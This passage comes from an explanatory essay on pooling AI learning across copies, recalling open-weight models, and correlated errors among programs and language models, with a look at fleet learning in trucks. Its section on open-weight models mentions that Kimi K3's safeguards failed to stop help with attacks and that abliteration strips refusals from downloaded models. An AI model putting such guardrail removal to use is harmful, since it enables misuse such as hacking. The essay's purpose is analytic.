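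Patel took the idea further that June, in effect extending Musk's claim about Tesla's cars to all work. A person who learns a trade can pass on only part of it, and only slowly. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that AI workers that learned on the job could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so a single model would effectively be learning every job in the economy. Patel thought such a model might soon become superintelligent even if nobody improved the underlying algorithms.

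Several things have to happen before one copy's experience can improve the others:

1. The copy must retain what it learns. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can keep written notes, but it has to find and reread them.
2. Somebody, or some automatic test, must judge whether the lesson is correct. Running a program may take seconds, while the results of a business decision may take years.
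3. The operator must combine the lessons. It could train a central model on the copies' records or use distillation, which trains one model to imitate the answers of others.
4. The central model must learn the new lesson without losing old skills, and must recognise when the lesson applies. An accountant's shortcut may be legal in one country and a crime in another.
5. The operator must test the result and send it to every copy.

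In the essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel envisions agents that do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model for distillation. Cursor's system is an early version of this for one occupation, and it uses the reward formula to bring the lessons back into the model.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel expected models' inability to learn on the job to remain a bottleneck for years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a serious gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic about how soon it would be solved. Patel also expected companies to release partial solutions as they found them, which would give competitors time to catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that businesses could get much more out of existing models by redesigning work around them,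 without waiting for models to learn as people do.

A more basic objection is that pooling spreads bad lessons as efficiently as good ones. Suppose each of 10,000 copies draws one false conclusion every 1,000 days. A central model that accepted everything would take in ten false conclusions a day. The operator could wait until three copies had reported the same lesson, but this would also delay true lessons that copies rarely have a chance to learn. And because the copies start out the same, three of them may have made the same mistake.

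Customers may also not allow an operator to pool what its AI learns from their work. A law firm will not want an AI worker to learn from its cases and then work for the other side. An operator could keep each client's lessons separate, and Cursor is exploring models tailored to particular organisations, but this leaves fewer lessons to share. Hayek's point about discovery also applies, because once every copy uses the best method that any of them has found, none will discover a better one unless the operator makes some of them experiment.

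### Models without a recall

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor can repair their products because customers reach the models through the companies' own systems. CTC Sentinel (2026) defines a closed model by this arrangement. The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch or recall the copies that people have downloaded.

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. In the meantime, two government institutes tested the model and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, but that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights on schedule under a restrictive licence. Such a licence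 is unlikely to deter criminals, even if it deters companies with lawyers.

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to limit misuse by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The model will probably keep some hacking skill, because much of that skill is ordinary programming ability, which the developer cannot remove without making the model less useful.

Removing the material is still a more durable precaution than training a model to refuse. People can alter open-weight models so they stop refusing, a process called abliteration, and CTC Sentinel found that the altered copies had almost no guardrails left. Restoring missing knowledge takes more effort, because someone has to collect the material and train the model on it. But the developer has to decide what to remove before publishing the weights. If researchers discover another dangerous ability a year later, the developer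 can try to keep it out of the next model, but anyone who has the old model can keep using it.

Supporters of open models reply that thousands of outsiders can inspect and improve them without the developer's permission. Cursor, for example, made Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. It used the same base for Composer 2.5, which rivals leading closed models at a fraction of the price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Although Moonshot cannot patch copies of K2.5 that others have downloaded, Cursor can patch the version it runs for its own customers.

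Open weights also make some faults easier to diagnose. If customers had been able to download Claude in August 2025, they could have rerun a failed prompt on their own machines to find out whether the model or Anthropic's servers caused the failure. They could also have kept a version they liked, even if Anthropic changed its defaults.

Outside repairs reach only the people who hear about them and choose to install them, so they will probably spread more slowly than an update from a central operator. This matters less for ordinary mistakes, because the people running the model want it to work. A hospital whose copy recommends the wrong drug doses has good reason to look for a better version. But someone using a copy to hack hospitals will ignore the repair, and neither Moonshot nor outside engineers can install it on that copy.

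## Experiments on independent versions and shared information

Having several independent operators protects people from a mistake only if some of the operators avoid it. Detectors with the same blind spot don't provide this protection, and neither did the regulators who left the 737 MAX flying after its first crash. Researchers have measured how often programmers and AI models that work separately make mistakes in the same places.

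### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several programmers separately write software to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed,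 and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of them.

If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. The probability that two or more fail together is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the failure rates in the experiment, this gives about 126 cases in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

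About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but not always when a computer rounds its numbers. A preliminary analysis found each shared fault at both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about what had given them the most trouble.

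Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method closer to the one the critics recommended and also found that programs did not fail independently. But their reply also contains good evidence that redundancy helps. Single programs failed on an average of 700 cases per million, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40, or 94 percent fewer. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on an average of about one case per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly 40.

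### The same specification forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI programming tools. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

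Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake when checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a small one would contain them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

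Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. These figures overstate the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the total. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting protects well against one bad version, but much less well against a misunderstanding that many programmers share.

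Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Asking a model to be more creative made almost no difference. This supports using competing models instead of asking one model for several answers, although the competing models' failures were still far from independent.

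### When language models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed among the wrong options |
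|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same basic architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. These and other characteristics explained about a third of the variation between pairs on HuggingFace and about three fifths on Helm.

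The comparison with guessing exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models may choose the same one. This could also partly explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They get the easy questions right, so a larger share of the questions they miss may have a tempting wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, so it is unclear whether rival models will make more similar mistakes as they improve.

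Newer measurements show how little an extra model may add. If n forecasters are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the correlation between different models' estimates was 0.59, and models from the same family were no more alike than others. At that correlation, even thirty estimates are worth less than two independent ones.

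A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models answered 84.3 percent of test questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because someone without the correct answers might not know which model was best.

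Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models had implied only about 2.3 percent. With so few shared failures, the true figure could easily be 3 or 8 percent, but pairwise correlations still cannot establish how often a whole group fails together. If three inspectors each miss half of all faults, and any two of them both miss a quarter, all three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no fault that all three miss. A regulator that relies on several detectors therefore needs to test the whole group on the same faults.

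### A better algorithm and worse hires

Errors can do extra damage when everyone uses the same system to choose among scarce options. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can hire worse people by switching to a more accurate algorithm. In their model, each firm hires one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

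If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators who disagree about the best candidate, the second firm gets its own evaluator's first choice. A first choice is better on average than a second choice, even when another evaluator disagrees with it. The algorithm therefore helps the firm that chooses first but may hurt the second firm more than it helps the first.

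A small example uses one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. The firms' own evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

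| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whether or not its rival does. But when both use it, each averages 123.6 instead of the 124.1 they would average with their own evaluators. The loss is small and disappears if the algorithm is good enough. One that put the best candidate first 64 percent of the time would raise both firms' average to 126.9.

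Later work also suggests that the danger is limited. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used a company's latest model. The latest models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy made up for the lost variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and concludes that the risk does not seem grave.

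Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the dangers of a single algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, show that a single system that combines many different algorithms can do at least as well as separate firms using them, and often better. They are unsure whether anyone could build such a system in practice. Somebody would have to create the different algorithms, and a company with no competitors might see little reason to pay for them.

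The hiring result applies to only part of error correction, because two firms cannot hire the same person but any number of operators can install the same good repair. Hiring is more like the search for a fault's cause by several engineering teams. If two teams work from the same ranked list of suspected causes, they will examine the top two between them. They may do better if each makes its own list, provided they avoid examining the same cause.

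### When researchers know too much about each other's results

Correlated errors can also come from sharing information. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers and a new treatment. They put the chance that it is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, respectively. The two who think it is probably better test it, and both get discouraging results. The chance of such a result is 40 percent if the new treatment is better and 60 percent if it is worse.

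If everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46 percent. All four then go back to the old treatment, and because using it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the optimist saw only one of the results, the estimate would be 56 percent and testing would continue. When the new treatment is better, there is a 16 percent chance that both results will be misleading.

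Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers who saw only the results of their two neighbours in a ring found the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, those with fewer connections tended to be more reliable but slower. If the new treatment was worse, every group reached the right conclusion, and the well-connected groups reached it sooner.

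*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, found that the advantage of fewer connections does not hold up when the model's numbers change. The example of the four researchers shows why it might not. If each of them ran a trial large enough to mislead only 10 percent of the time, any two trials would both mislead only 1 percent of the time, and sharing the results would be much safer.

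A central operator can instead share all the results but keep someone testing the unpopular option. For example, a carmaker might leave an apparently worse braking program on a few test cars until it had enough evidence to be sure, while the rest of the fleet used the other program.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar problem in 2007 with a different kind of simulation. Each of 100 simulated people had a solution consisting of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on several others, so a solution that no single change could improve might still be far from the best. In each round, people copied a neighbour whose solution was better. If no neighbour had a better one, they tried changing one of their own choices at random. When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved quickly but soon settled on one solution. People arranged in a line, who could see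 only those next to them, improved slowly but ended up with better solutions because they kept more alternatives in use.

### People searching for oil

In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported the opposite result from 256 online experiments with people. Groups of 16 played a game of searching a map for oil. In each round, players chose a place to drill and saw how much they and their neighbours in the network had earned. The map had one main peak and many smaller ones, which should have favoured slow communication, but groups did better when information could reach everyone in fewer steps.

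Several differences between the tasks help to explain this:

- **Freedom to explore.** Lazer and Friedman's simulated people always copied a better neighbour, and could otherwise change only one choice at a time. Mason and Watts's players could drill anywhere on the map, and they could keep exploring after seeing a better result nearby.
- **Time.** The game lasted only 15 rounds, so a network that would have found a better answer eventually might not have had time to catch up. Lazer and Friedman's line overtook the fully connected group only in the long run.
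- **What players could learn.** A player could return to any part of the map and see what it was worth. Zollman's researchers learned about the new treatment only from uncertain results, and learned nothing once everyone had abandoned it.
- **The networks.** Every player had exactly three neighbours, and only the pattern of connections varied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that faster communication can help, but it did not test a group in which everyone sees everything.

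The human experiment is better evidence of how people behave, since the simulations only assume that behaviour. But its task was closer to finding a known kind of fault than to choosing between designs. If one engineer finds a software patch that clearly stops a crash, everyone should learn of it at once. There is more reason for some teams to ignore early results for a while when those results only slightly favour one design of driving software over another.

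Mason and Watts also found that players who copied tended to earn more than their groupmates, but groups did better when their members explored more. Competing firms are similarly tempted to let others pay for experiments and then copy the results. A central operator doesn't face this temptation, because it benefits from whatever any part of its fleet discovers, although its managers may still dislike paying for experiments that will probably fail.

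### Trucks that share a group policy

Vehicles in a fleet can share what they learn without all behaving identically. In *Shared Learning of Powertrain Control Policies for Vehicle Fleets*, Kerbel, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024) simulated commercial vehicles that learned when to change gear and how much engine power to use. Each vehicle drove a random selection of routes and developed its own policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

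A central coordinator regularly collected the vehicles' policies and used distillation to combine them into one group policy, giving more weight to actions that had worked well. It sent the group policy back to the vehicles, which did not have to obey it. They went on learning from their own routes but received a bonus for acting as the group policy would. The system as a whole tried to maximise

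J = Σᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ(rᵢ + ζᵢ log π_g − λᵢ log πᵢ)].

Here rᵢ is vehicle i's reward, which is higher when the vehicle uses less fuel, follows the driver's demands closely and changes gear less often. π_g and πᵢ are the probabilities that the group policy and the vehicle's own policy give to its action, and γ discounts later rewards. The weight λᵢ encourages the vehicle to keep trying different actions. The weight ζᵢ sets how strongly the vehicle is drawn towards the group. When ζᵢ is zero, each vehicle learns alone, and as it rises, the vehicles behave more alike. An engineer can therefore adjust how much variety the fleet keeps instead of choosing between complete independence and complete uniformity.

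On suburban routes, vehicles that shared a group policy eventually averaged 8.5 percent better fuel economy than vehicles that learned alone. They also differed less from one another and adapted better to new routes. Kerbel and colleagues report that their method also outperformed a centralized learner, but the 8.5 percent figure does not describe that comparison. The centralized learner was a modified version of one existing algorithm, so a better central method might have performed as well as theirs.

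This is encouraging evidence for fleets whose vehicles work in different conditions. A truck that works in the hills can keep habits that suit hills and still learn from trucks in the city. But all the vehicles used the same learning algorithm and had the same kinds of goals. If the reward formula had left out something important, such as wear on the brakes, every vehicle would have learned to neglect it. The differences between the vehicles came from their routes, whereas competing manufacturers may also disagree about what to measure.

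Similar gains in safety are unlikely. A truck can measure its fuel use continuously, and a poor choice of gear usually wastes only a little fuel, so the learner gets plenty of feedback without doing much harm. A fault that causes one crash per million miles provides almost no feedback, so engineers would still need to pool crash and near-miss records from many trucks. They would also need to test possible remedies away from public roads, because a mistake in avoiding a collision can do far more harm than a mistake in saving fuel.
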